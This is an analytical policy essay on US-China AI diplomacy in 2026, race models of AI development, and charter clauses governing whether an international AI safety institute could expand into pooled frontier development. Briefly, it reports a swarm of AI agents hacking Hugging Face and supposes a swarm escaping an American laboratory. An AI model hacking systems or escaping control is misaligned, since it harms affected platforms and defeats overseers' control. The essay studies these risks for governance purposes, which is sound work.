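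China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, but the meeting went ahead. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government explained how this would work or how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

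China's account of the meeting did not mention military limits, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers other military operations.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or give a date (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). At the same press conference he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December.

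### What each side said about slowing down

Neither government promised to slow AI development. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). After the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

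Xi spoke more about safety, saying at the September summit that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). But he did not offer to limit how fast China develops AI, and Beijing has objected to measures that would make it harder for China to catch up.

Trump's tone had changed by November. He said AI "may be too super" and that both leaders wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). But guardrails can restrict what people do with AI without restricting how quickly they build it, as the understanding on military decisions does.

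There is little evidence that Washington used safety cooperation to justify racing. Trump defended racing openly and cited China as the reason. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). Bessent came a little closer in a November interview, in which he praised the military understanding, said competition would not affect it, and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But he did not say the understanding made the race acceptable.

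Safety cooperation is more useful as cover for racing to a government whose voters or partners want restraint than to one that is proud of racing and needs no excuse. China may be a better example of a government that needs cover than the United States, since it presents itself as a responsible power to countries that are worried about AI. The United States could become one if more of its voters turned against the race.

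### Why the same facts fit both readings

The events of 2026 could be the start of deeper cooperation. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, suggests that the two governments begin by naming emergency contacts, and expects this could grow into a fuller system for handling crises. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, notes that the countries can set up an alert system without trusting each other, because they only have to accept that they share some dangers.

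The same events could also be harmless gestures while the race continues undiminished. Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher on AI governance, told Lim and Kok that "little will change" in the competition. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, said after the Shenzhen summit that it would not change America's choice of strategic competition (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

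| What happened | As a stepping stone | As a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The September talks left out chip controls | The governments kept safety apart from their main quarrel | They chose a subject that would restrain neither of them |
| The presidents met days after the new chip rule | Cooperation survived a serious dispute | Cooperation did nothing to prevent the dispute |
| The Treasury led the dialogue and helped to write the rule | The people in the safety talks have the power to make larger deals | The same people can pursue both policies without choosing |
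| Trump promised joint guardrails | Small talks led to a bigger promise | The promise cost nothing and may relieve pressure for a real limit |

In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite. If the talks had depended on a truce in technology policy, Beijing would probably have cancelled the meeting or refused to discuss AI. It did neither, which suggests that safety talks can survive disputes over technology policy, but perhaps only because so little depends on the talks.

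Trump went from leaving AI alone to promising guardrails in eight weeks, and the dialogue began during that time. But the Republicans also lost ground in the midterm elections, and a growing number of technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director. These could explain the change even if the dialogue had no effect.

Better evidence would be a warning that embarrassed the government that sent it. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm escaped from an American laboratory and Washington told Beijing within hours, the channel between them would have changed what a government was willing to reveal. It would have changed much less if each side used it only to complain about the other's companies.

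The content of the guardrails would also help show whether the cooperation is more than a gesture. A rule that both governments already follow would be shallow, as Downs and his colleagues use the word. A verifiable limit on large training runs would require both sides to give something up, so it would be hard to explain as a gesture.

These signs would show whether the talks were leading towards limits, not towards pooled development. Nothing announced in 2026 involved building AI together, and the chip rule makes joint development less plausible, since the United States is trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting its best chips.

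### When safer means faster

Safety research can fail to reduce risk even if nobody uses it as an excuse to race, because people sometimes take more risks when they are better protected. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

Suppose a state chooses a speed *s* for AI development, from 0 (none) to 1 (as fast as possible). The chance of a disaster is *r* × *s*, where *r* is the chance at full speed. The state gains *s* if there is no disaster and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is *s*(1 − *r* × *s*).

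If *r* is 1, a speed of 0.5 gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Speeds of 0.4 and 0.6 both give 0.24, so 0.5 is best. In general, the best speed is 1 ÷ (2*r*), up to the maximum of 1. The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that the state also loses 0.5 in a disaster, half of what it could gain at full speed.

| Danger at full speed (*r*) | Best speed | Expected gain | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if one also costs 0.5 |
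|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |

Research that halves the danger, *r*, from 1 to 0.5 leaves the chance of disaster at 50%, because the state doubles its speed. The state's expected gain also doubles, but a country that would suffer from a disaster and share none of the gain is no safer. Once the state is going as fast as it can, further research reduces the risk, and at *r* = 0.25 the chance of disaster falls to 25%.

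A state that also loses something in a disaster starts out more cautious, so it has more room to speed up. If research halves the danger at any given speed, the state speeds up so much that its chance of disaster rises from 25% to about 38%. Cutting the danger by three-quarters only brings that chance back to 25%.

The example assumes that the state knows how dangerous the technology is and has no rivals. If it has a rival, going slowly also risks letting the rival win.

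### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival winning, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

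If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.2, its precautions are 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If it took more, the other team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. Doubling the enmity to 0.4 halves the leader's precautions and raises the chance of disaster to 75%.

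Diplomacy that reduces hostility therefore makes the race safer in this model, even if neither side promises to slow down. The effect of chip controls is less clear, because they could lengthen the American lead, letting American laboratories take more care, but could also increase enmity. If the lead and enmity both doubled, precautions would stay the same. A longer lead also helps only if the leader uses the extra time for safety.

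Armstrong and colleagues do not model safety research, but it is easy to add to their model, and the result depends on what the research does. If the lead stays at 0.1 and the enmity at 0.2, and research means that a given level of precaution slows a team by a fifth less, the leader's precautions rise from 0.5 to 0.625 and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 38%.

If the research instead makes AI a fifth less dangerous for a team that takes no precautions, that team's chance of disaster falls from 100% to 80%. The trailing team now risks less by cutting corners, so the leader has to reduce its precautions to 0.25 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster is then 80% × 0.75 = 60%, higher than before the research. Larger improvements do help. If the danger without precautions falls to 50%, the chance of disaster is 45%, and at 25% it is about 23%.

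*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models races between states, but gives more weight to how dangerous the technology itself is. Armstrong and colleagues treat that danger as fixed, so in their model a race becomes safer only if the winner takes more care. When the danger can change, states may respond to a safer technology by taking less care, so technical progress doesn't guarantee a safer race.

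A joint institute could therefore do more good by making safeguards less burdensome than by making accidents less damaging. Developers have one less reason to skip a safeguard if it barely slows a model down. An incident channel limits the damage after something has gone wrong but doesn't make prevention easier. In theory it could encourage a little more risk-taking, although a channel that isn't working can't have done so yet.

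The models are simplified. Governments cannot measure their lead or the danger precisely, and a race may last for years without a single winner. The models are useful for showing that safety research can backfire, but not for predicting how often it will.

### Research that reveals danger

Safety research can also show that AI is more dangerous than governments thought. Suppose a state develops at full speed because it believes that *r* is 0.5, but the true figure is 1, which makes a disaster certain at that speed. If a joint test reveals the true figure, the state slows to half speed and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. Findings that improve safeguards, by contrast, might make the state speed up.

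Companies responded to bad news in this way in 2026. In September, after several incidents with AI agents, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said their companies would slow development. The news did not come from joint research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to slow down but warned at the same time that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

Sharing a safety finding eases the worry about slowing down alone. If only the United States learned of a danger, it would have to slow down alone or carry on. If the United States and a rival both saw the same test results and trusted them, each would have its own reason to slow down. Soviet and American engineers similarly used flight data to settle what had happened in the hard docking during the 1975 Apollo-Soyuz mission.

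In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, or even their own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. A joint institute would ideally tell both governments how models fail without revealing who is ahead. That is difficult with hacking tests, because a successful attack reveals both a risk and how capable the model is. Sharing ways of testing advanced AI, as in the plan Bessent described before Shenzhen, is safer in this respect than sharing the results.

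### Rivals that race anyway

Safety research can lead a state to speed up only if danger had been holding it back. If Washington and Beijing are already developing AI as fast as they can because each fears the other, the research can't make them go faster. Halving the danger at that speed would then halve the chance of disaster, for example from 50% to 25%.

Trump's remarks suggest that the American government was not holding back in 2026, which weakens the argument that safety research speeds up the race. The more determined governments are to race, the more they need the research and the less it changes their speed. The argument applies better to the companies that did slow down, since better safeguards would remove their reason for caution. Those companies may be right to speed up if the safeguards work, but pressure from rivals will tempt them to conclude too soon that the safeguards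 do work.

A limit on speed would prevent the problem. If an agreement held the state in the first example to a speed of 0.5, research that halved the danger from 1 to 0.5 would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%, instead of leaving it unchanged. But the state would want to go faster as AI became safer, so the research would increase the pressure to relax the limit.

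## Writing a charter that allows or prevents expansion

As governments learn how dangerous AI is, they may want a joint institute to do more or less. How easily they can change its role depends partly on its charter, the agreement that sets out what the institute may do, who belongs to it and how members can change the terms.

Although a charter cannot make governments want pooled development, it can specify how many of them must agree before the institute starts building frontier models, how long the change takes, and what an objecting member can do.

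### Purpose

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has a narrow purpose clause. Under Article II, CERN does only "pure scientific and fundamental" research, has no concern with military work, and must publish its results or make them generally available. It is also limited to listed activities, mainly running laboratories for high-energy particle research and organising scientific cooperation. If an AI safety institute's charter had a similar list that left out training models, its members would have to amend the charter before the institute could train a model.

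Article III of the IAEA's Statute is much broader. It lets the agency assist the research, development and practical use of atomic energy for any peaceful purpose. The agency may also acquire its own facilities when those available to it are inadequate or offered only on terms it considers unsatisfactory. If a company refused it access, an AI institute with a similar clause could build its own model.

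Article III of the IAEA's statute also lets the agency apply safeguards to any arrangement between states that ask for them. Because of this broad wording, members did not have to give the agency a new function when the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors. According to the IAEA, every amendment to the statute that had taken effect by 2024 concerned Article VI, on the membership of the agency's Board of Governors.

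A ban on military work reassures cautious states, such as Sweden and Switzerland, which joined ESRO but not ELDO. It also makes a frontier project harder to justify, because armed forces can use a frontier model whatever its makers intended. The IAEA's version is looser, since the agency must keep its assistance from serving military purposes, but only "so far as it is able".

### Amendments

Any change to the CERN Convention needs written acceptance from every member. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs approval by two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference, then ratification by two-thirds of all members. It then binds every member, but a member that will not accept it may withdraw from the agency.

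Suppose an institute has ten members and each is 90% likely to accept an amendment, independently of the others. The chance that all ten accept is about 35%, while the chance that at least seven do is about 99%. If each is 60% likely, those chances fall to under 1% and about 38%. Real governments influence one another, so the gap would usually be smaller, but under a unanimity rule the least willing member can still block an amendment.

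Unanimity has sometimes worked better than the two-thirds rule. CERN's Council recommended amendments in December 1967, and they came into force in January 1971. The amended text provides for a second laboratory with a much larger accelerator. The original wording (FCDO, 1960) fixed CERN's seat at Geneva, but members can now move it to another of CERN's laboratories by a two-thirds vote.

In October 1999, the IAEA's members approved an amendment to change the composition of its Board. By June 2025, 68 of the 120 members needed had ratified it, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The United States, Russia and China were not among them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists two later ratifications, by Niger and Senegal. At the recent rate of about two a year, the remaining 50 ratifications would take about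 25 years. A second amendment from 1999, which would merely replace yearly budgets with two-year ones, had not taken effect by 2024 either.

Whether a charter requires unanimity or a two-thirds majority for amendments matters a great deal for a small institute, but for a large one the need for national ratification may matter more. CERN had about a dozen members when it amended its Convention, and all of them wanted to build accelerators. The IAEA has about 180 members, and many have little reason to ratify amendments quickly.

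### New powers without an amendment

Governments can avoid having to ratify new work by letting the members' council approve it. At CERN, a two-thirds majority of all members of the Council can approve any new programme that fits the Convention's list of activities. Widening the list requires unanimity and ratification. An AI institute could copy this arrangement, and its founders would then argue mostly about what to put on the list.

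The 1957 Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, had a more flexible clause. Under Article 235, the member governments could vote unanimously, on a proposal from the Commission, to give the Community a power that the treaty had not granted but that it needed to achieve one of its objectives. In the 1970s they used the article to set up a fund for poorer regions and to protect wild birds.

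In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Community could not use Article 235 to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because joining would go beyond the treaty's framework. National parliaments had reason to dislike a clause that let ministers extend the Community's powers without their approval. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the German government needs parliament's approval before it votes for a measure under the article's successor.

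A clause like Article 235 would suit governments that expect to have to respond quickly to an AI accident. Each would keep its veto, but ministers could agree within weeks instead of waiting years for parliaments to approve. Whether they could use the clause to build a frontier model would depend on the institute's objectives. If the objective were "to make advanced AI safe", ministers could argue that they needed a model of their own. They could hardly argue this if the objective were "to improve the measurement of AI systems", which is close to what the International Network does now.

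### Interim terms and review dates

Founders who cannot agree on permanent terms can adopt temporary ones and set a date to renegotiate. The satellite organisation Intelsat began this way in 1964. Its interim agreements gave a majority of the votes to Comsat, the American company that managed the system. These agreements were to stay in force until permanent ones replaced them. The permanent agreements, signed in 1971, took effect in 1973 and ended the American majority.

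The interim terms let governments start early, while the United States had most of the technology, and gave the others a promise that they could renegotiate later. But renegotiation doesn't guarantee a better deal. If the old terms continue until members agree on new ones, whoever benefits most from them has little reason to hurry.

Forethought's draft treaty copies this device. The treaty is interim, and members must make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. It sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any amendment. With the votes of all eight other founders, who hold 15% between them, it would have 67%, just enough to pass one.

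The date is also late. If AGI soon gave the project the overwhelming advantage that Forethought thinks it might, other members would have much more bargaining power before AGI than five years after it.

A safety institute could set an earlier date. The IAEA Statute put the question of a general review on the agenda of the General Conference's fifth annual session, where a simple majority could decide whether to hold one. The clause therefore forced no change. But a government that wants to expand the institute could appear to be attacking it by starting the discussion, and a fixed date removes the need to do so.

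### Optional programmes

ESRO's members developed optional programmes to stop disputes over money from breaking up the organisation. CERN's Convention has a similar system. Each member tells the Council which programmes it will join, and must join at least one that belongs to the basic programme. It pays only for the programmes it has joined and normally has no vote on the rest. If a decision about a programme needs the support of two-thirds of all members, it also needs the support of two-thirds of that programme's participants.

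CERN's Council can also set a minimum period for taking part in a programme and a limit on the programme's spending during that time. The Council can then change either one only if no participant votes against it. Each government therefore knows the most it can lose, and its partners know how long they can count on its money.

A country that joins a programme late has to pay towards what the others have already spent, and its payment reduces their contributions. Suppose six countries each spend €5 billion on a shared computing centre and a seventh later joins on equal terms. It would pay about €4.3 billion, and the six would each get back about €0.7 billion. Without this rule, every country would have a reason to let others go first.

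The IAEA has a looser version. Under Article XI of its statute, any member or group of members can ask the agency to help with a project, for example by obtaining materials or finding experts. Those members run the project, and the others do not have to take part. Similarly, an AI institute could lend staff and secure buildings to a few members that wanted to build a model together, without building the model itself.

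### Admission of members

CERN admits a new member only if every existing member agrees. The IAEA admits a country if its Board recommends it and its General Conference approves it, each by simple majority. Easy admission makes an institution more representative, but it also changes who will vote on later proposals. An institute that began with seven countries that favored pooling and then admitted five that opposed it would no longer have a two-thirds majority for a pooled project.

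The Centre for Future Generations tries to combine the benefits of both approaches in its European blueprint. Full members would vote and could use the institution's most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and have access only to less sensitive work, such as basic research and cloud-based products. An existing member would sponsor each applicant and handle the early talks. Expansion could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders, so that newcomers could not outvote the founders on the institution's mission. Members could suspend a country's voting rights, or expel it for a serious breach such as passing on technology without permission.

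Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three tiers of membership for the Network. Core members would have established safety institutes and full votes, associate members would join working groups without votes, and observers would contribute to particular projects. They suggested that particular Chinese researchers or university centres could join one of the two lower tiers, since the United States and its allies might not accept the Chinese government as a member.

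Membership tiers make it easier to include a rival in research without giving it a veto over what the institute later becomes. But a government in a lower tier can see that the others might build something without it, so a rival such as China might prefer to stay out, or ask for full membership to prevent expansion.

### Staff, secrecy, property and computers

At both CERN and the IAEA, staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. This gives staff more freedom to propose new work. But under its Statute, the IAEA should also keep its permanent staff to a minimum. An institute that relied on seconded staff because of a similar rule would probably find it harder to become a development project, because training a frontier model takes a stable team.

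Publication rules can block expansion more firmly. If an AI institute had to publish all its results, as CERN does, it might have to release the weights of any model it trained, and few governments would pay billions to give a frontier model to everyone. But an institute that could keep nothing secret would struggle to test companies' unreleased models. IAEA staff must protect industrial secrets and other confidential information, and a safety institute would need a similar rule from the start. A later pooled project could then use the institute's secure offices and procedures.

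Neither CERN nor the IAEA can force governments to share information. CERN's members can withhold information if they think releasing it would harm their security, and IAEA members decide for themselves which of their information would help the agency. An AI institute with the same terms would have no right to see a member's best models.

Adan and colleagues, much like Bucknall and colleagues, distinguished techniques that could help a competitor from standards that are safe to share. They also warned that companies might refuse voluntary testing if the results went to every member.

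Ownership of an institute's work affects whether it can pay for its own growth. In Forethought's draft, the project owns the models it produces. The Centre for Future Generations would license some models to trusted companies and give companies that fund a programme part of the rights to its results. A safety institute could charge for its safeguards and use the income to expand, but fewer developers would adopt them. Free licences would do more for safety but leave the institute dependent on its members' contributions.

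The most tangible limit a charter could set is on computing power. It could forbid the institute to own a large cluster, or cap the size of any training run. The worldwide limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would work as such a cap. A cap in FLOP would stay effective longer than a limit on the number of chips, because chips improve.

Governments that allow a large cluster also have to decide where to put it. The IAEA must store the nuclear material that members give it so that large amounts don't build up in one country or region. Forethought's draft would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the technology allows, it would also require at least six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights.

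### A framework first, protocols later

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes spreading these decisions over several treaties. Governments would first sign a short convention with shared aims, principles and a regular conference of members. To reach agreement quickly, they would leave most new institutions to later protocols, which each state could sign or refuse.

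The first protocol would deal with risks to public safety and sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk to global public safety | Who could develop the system |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, under whatever rules each country chooses |
| Manageable | Licensed developers that meet common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safeguards exist |

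The joint laboratory would do safety research and would also be the only place in the world that could train models above the highest licensed level. It would therefore be both a safety institute and a pooled project from the start. A scientific commission would keep its assessment of each type of AI up to date, and a political council would set the thresholds. If the commission decided that a type of model was more dangerous than it had thought, work on that type could move from companies to the laboratory without a new treaty.

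The laboratory's size would depend on how AI develops. If progress were slow and safety research succeeded, it might have few or no frontier models to build. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, many more systems would move to the laboratory, though even it would not train the most powerful ones. The protocol therefore allows for both expansion and a halt, which should make it acceptable to people who disagree about how hard alignment is.

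A framework convention commits governments to very little, so few are afraid to sign it, but they can also sign it and go no further. The ozone convention soon led to binding limits, but the United States joined the UN climate convention and then rejected the binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also propose letting a core group adopt the safety protocol first, but the joint laboratory's monopoly would work only if every country able to train the models it covers joined or complied.

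The International Network has even looser terms. Its founding documents are not binding, and in November 2024, according to Adan and colleagues, it had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. That made it easy to change. The members agreed on its new name and focus at one meeting in San Diego, according to the UK government, and nobody had to ratify the changes.

| Arrangement | How it could take on more | What could stop it |
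|---|---|---|
| International Network | Members agree at a meeting | It has no powers, budget or staff to build on |
| European blueprint | A supermajority of full members and another of founders | The founders, or a lack of money |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The United States alone |
| Framework convention | A new protocol, or a decision that some AI is riskier | States that refuse to sign the protocol |

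The European blueprint and Forethought's treaty would both start with a development project, so their rules on growth protect control of an existing project. A safety institute's founders would be deciding whether to allow such a project at all.

### The cost of an open door

A charter that lets an institute expand may drive away states that want only research. Suppose a government values the institute's research at 3 and puts the harm of being drawn into pooled development at 20. If it sees a 20% chance of being drawn in, membership is worth 3 − (0.2 × 20) = −1, and it stays out.

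Now suppose the charter lets members refuse any programme, and this government would lose only 2 if others built a model without it. Membership is then worth 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so the government joins. An optional programme therefore satisfies a government that mainly objects to paying or sharing control.

A charter that allows the institute to expand into frontier AI development does not satisfy a government that thinks such development is dangerous whoever does it. That government will want a veto or a purpose clause that rules out training, and may refuse to fund or endorse the institute without one. A rival government that worries more about other members' models than about the cost would want the same protections.

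Companies may also hesitate to give access to their models to outsiders who could one day become competitors. If the charter permitted the institute to build models, it could lose that access in its first year, long before it trained any of its own. Losing access might push the institute towards building models, at the expense of the testing it was set up to do.

A closed charter also drives some members away. In 1970 France said it would leave ESRO unless the organisation took on more than pure science. Governments that want a pooled project might decline to commit money and good researchers to an institute that could never become one. Founders therefore have to guess which group the institute needs more. That is probably the cautious states if its main aim is broad agreement on testing standards, and the ambitious ones if most of its members want to depend less on American companies.

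### Clauses against substitution

An institute can also weaken demand for stronger measures, and amendment rules do little about that. The Asia-Pacific Partnership's members promised that it would not replace the Kyoto Protocol, but there was no consequence for a government that treated it as a replacement. A useful clause would require someone to act if a government did so.

The most promising is a duty to report when research no longer suffices. The IAEA offers a precedent. Under Article III of its Statute, if its work raises a question that belongs to the UN Security Council, the agency must notify the Council. An AI institute could have to tell its members, and the public, when either of these things happened:

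- it had been unable to test the leading companies' newest models for six months;
- it had found a serious danger for which it knew no adequate safeguard.

Members would then have to reply in writing within, say, six months. They could choose binding rules for companies, inspections, a halt, a pooled project or no action, but would have to give reasons. The report should not recommend pooling automatically, because the right response to a dangerous model may be to stop building it.

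The duty would make it harder to use the institute as an excuse. A minister who pointed to the institute after an accident would have to explain why its own staff had said research was not enough. A public report could also maintain support for stronger measures, as candid explanations did in the nudge experiments, though far fewer people would read it.

Staff who wanted a larger institute could exaggerate its limits, and those who feared for their funding could hide them. Preset conditions, like the two above, leave less to their judgement. The Centre for Future Generations suggests something similar for its own institution, a "Responsible Governance Plan" that lists the events that would require new checks and what those checks would be. A board of independent experts would draft the plan. The experts would propose their own successors, subject to the members' approval.

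Founders could also make the institute expire after eight years unless members renewed it. Governments would then have to decide whether they still wanted only research, instead of letting the institute continue out of habit. But a useful institute could close because of an unrelated quarrel. A review at a fixed date, with the institute continuing in the meantime, is safer for the research but does less to prevent the institute from becoming a substitute for pooled development.

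### Two charters for the same institute

Suppose that ten middle-sized countries set up a joint safety institute. The table gives two possible charters in plain words.

| Clause | Open charter | Closed charter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The institute shall reduce the risks of advanced AI by peaceful means. It may build models if it cannot get adequate access to existing ones. | The institute shall test models that others have built and publish methods for testing them. It shall do nothing else. |
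| New work | Two-thirds of all members may approve a programme. Members that do not join it do not pay for it. | Every member must agree to new work, and every member shall pay for it. |
| Amendments | An amendment binds everyone once two-thirds of members have ratified it. A member that objects may leave. | Every member must ratify an amendment. |
| New members | Two-thirds of members must agree. | Every member must agree. |
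| Secrecy | Staff shall protect companies' secrets and any finding that could cause serious harm. | Staff shall protect companies' secrets and publish everything else. |
| Computers | The institute may buy the computers its programmes need. | The institute may rent computers for testing. It shall not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. |
| Review | Members shall decide in the fifth year whether research is still enough. Staff shall report to them first. | None. |

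In the fifth year, the leading companies stop giving the institute early access to new models. Its director proposes that the institute train its own frontier model instead. Six members want to take part. A seventh doesn't want to pay but has no objection. Three oppose it, two because they think the project is dangerous and one because it would compete with a company in its own country.

Under the open charter, the staff have just reported on whether research is enough, so no one has to force the proposal onto the ministers' agenda. Opponents first argue that the institute still has adequate access because it can download open-weight models less than a year behind the frontier. If that argument fails, the proposal passes by seven to three, with exactly the seven votes it needs. The seventh country can therefore ask for something in return for its vote, such as a data centre on its territory.

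The six participants then have to fund the project. If it cost €30–35 billion, like the first three years of the European blueprint, equal shares would be €5–6 billion each. The charter gives them a legal structure and a staff, but a finance minister can still refuse to pay. The three opponents may leave, and companies may end their remaining cooperation with an institute that now competes with them.

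Under the closed charter, the proposal fails because training a frontier model is outside the institute's purpose and above its computing limit, and any one of the three opponents can block an amendment. The six supporters can still pool their AI development under a new treaty, which the opponents cannot veto, but they have to negotiate it from the beginning. CERN's members took just over three years to bring agreed amendments into force. A new organisation for a more contested technology would probably take at least as long.

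Meanwhile the closed institute keeps all ten members and has no product of its own to favour when it tests others'. The three opponents can also tell voters that ten governments are already working together on AI safety. That may be enough for some of the six to drop the idea.

The difference would be smaller if the three opponents had refused to sign the open charter. The open institute would then have had seven members and an easy vote in year five, but it would also have had less money, fewer researchers and less influence over testing standards for five years.

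Adding one sentence would change the closed charter considerably: "Any group of members may set up a separate project, and the institute shall lend it staff and rent it secure buildings at a fair price." The six could then start with people who had worked together for five years, the other four would pay nothing, and the institute could keep testing companies' models without building its own. Companies would want a guarantee that staff on loan would not take their secrets to the project. The member protecting its own company might accept this arrangement, but the two that thought the project dangerous probably would not, because their institute would be helping to build it.
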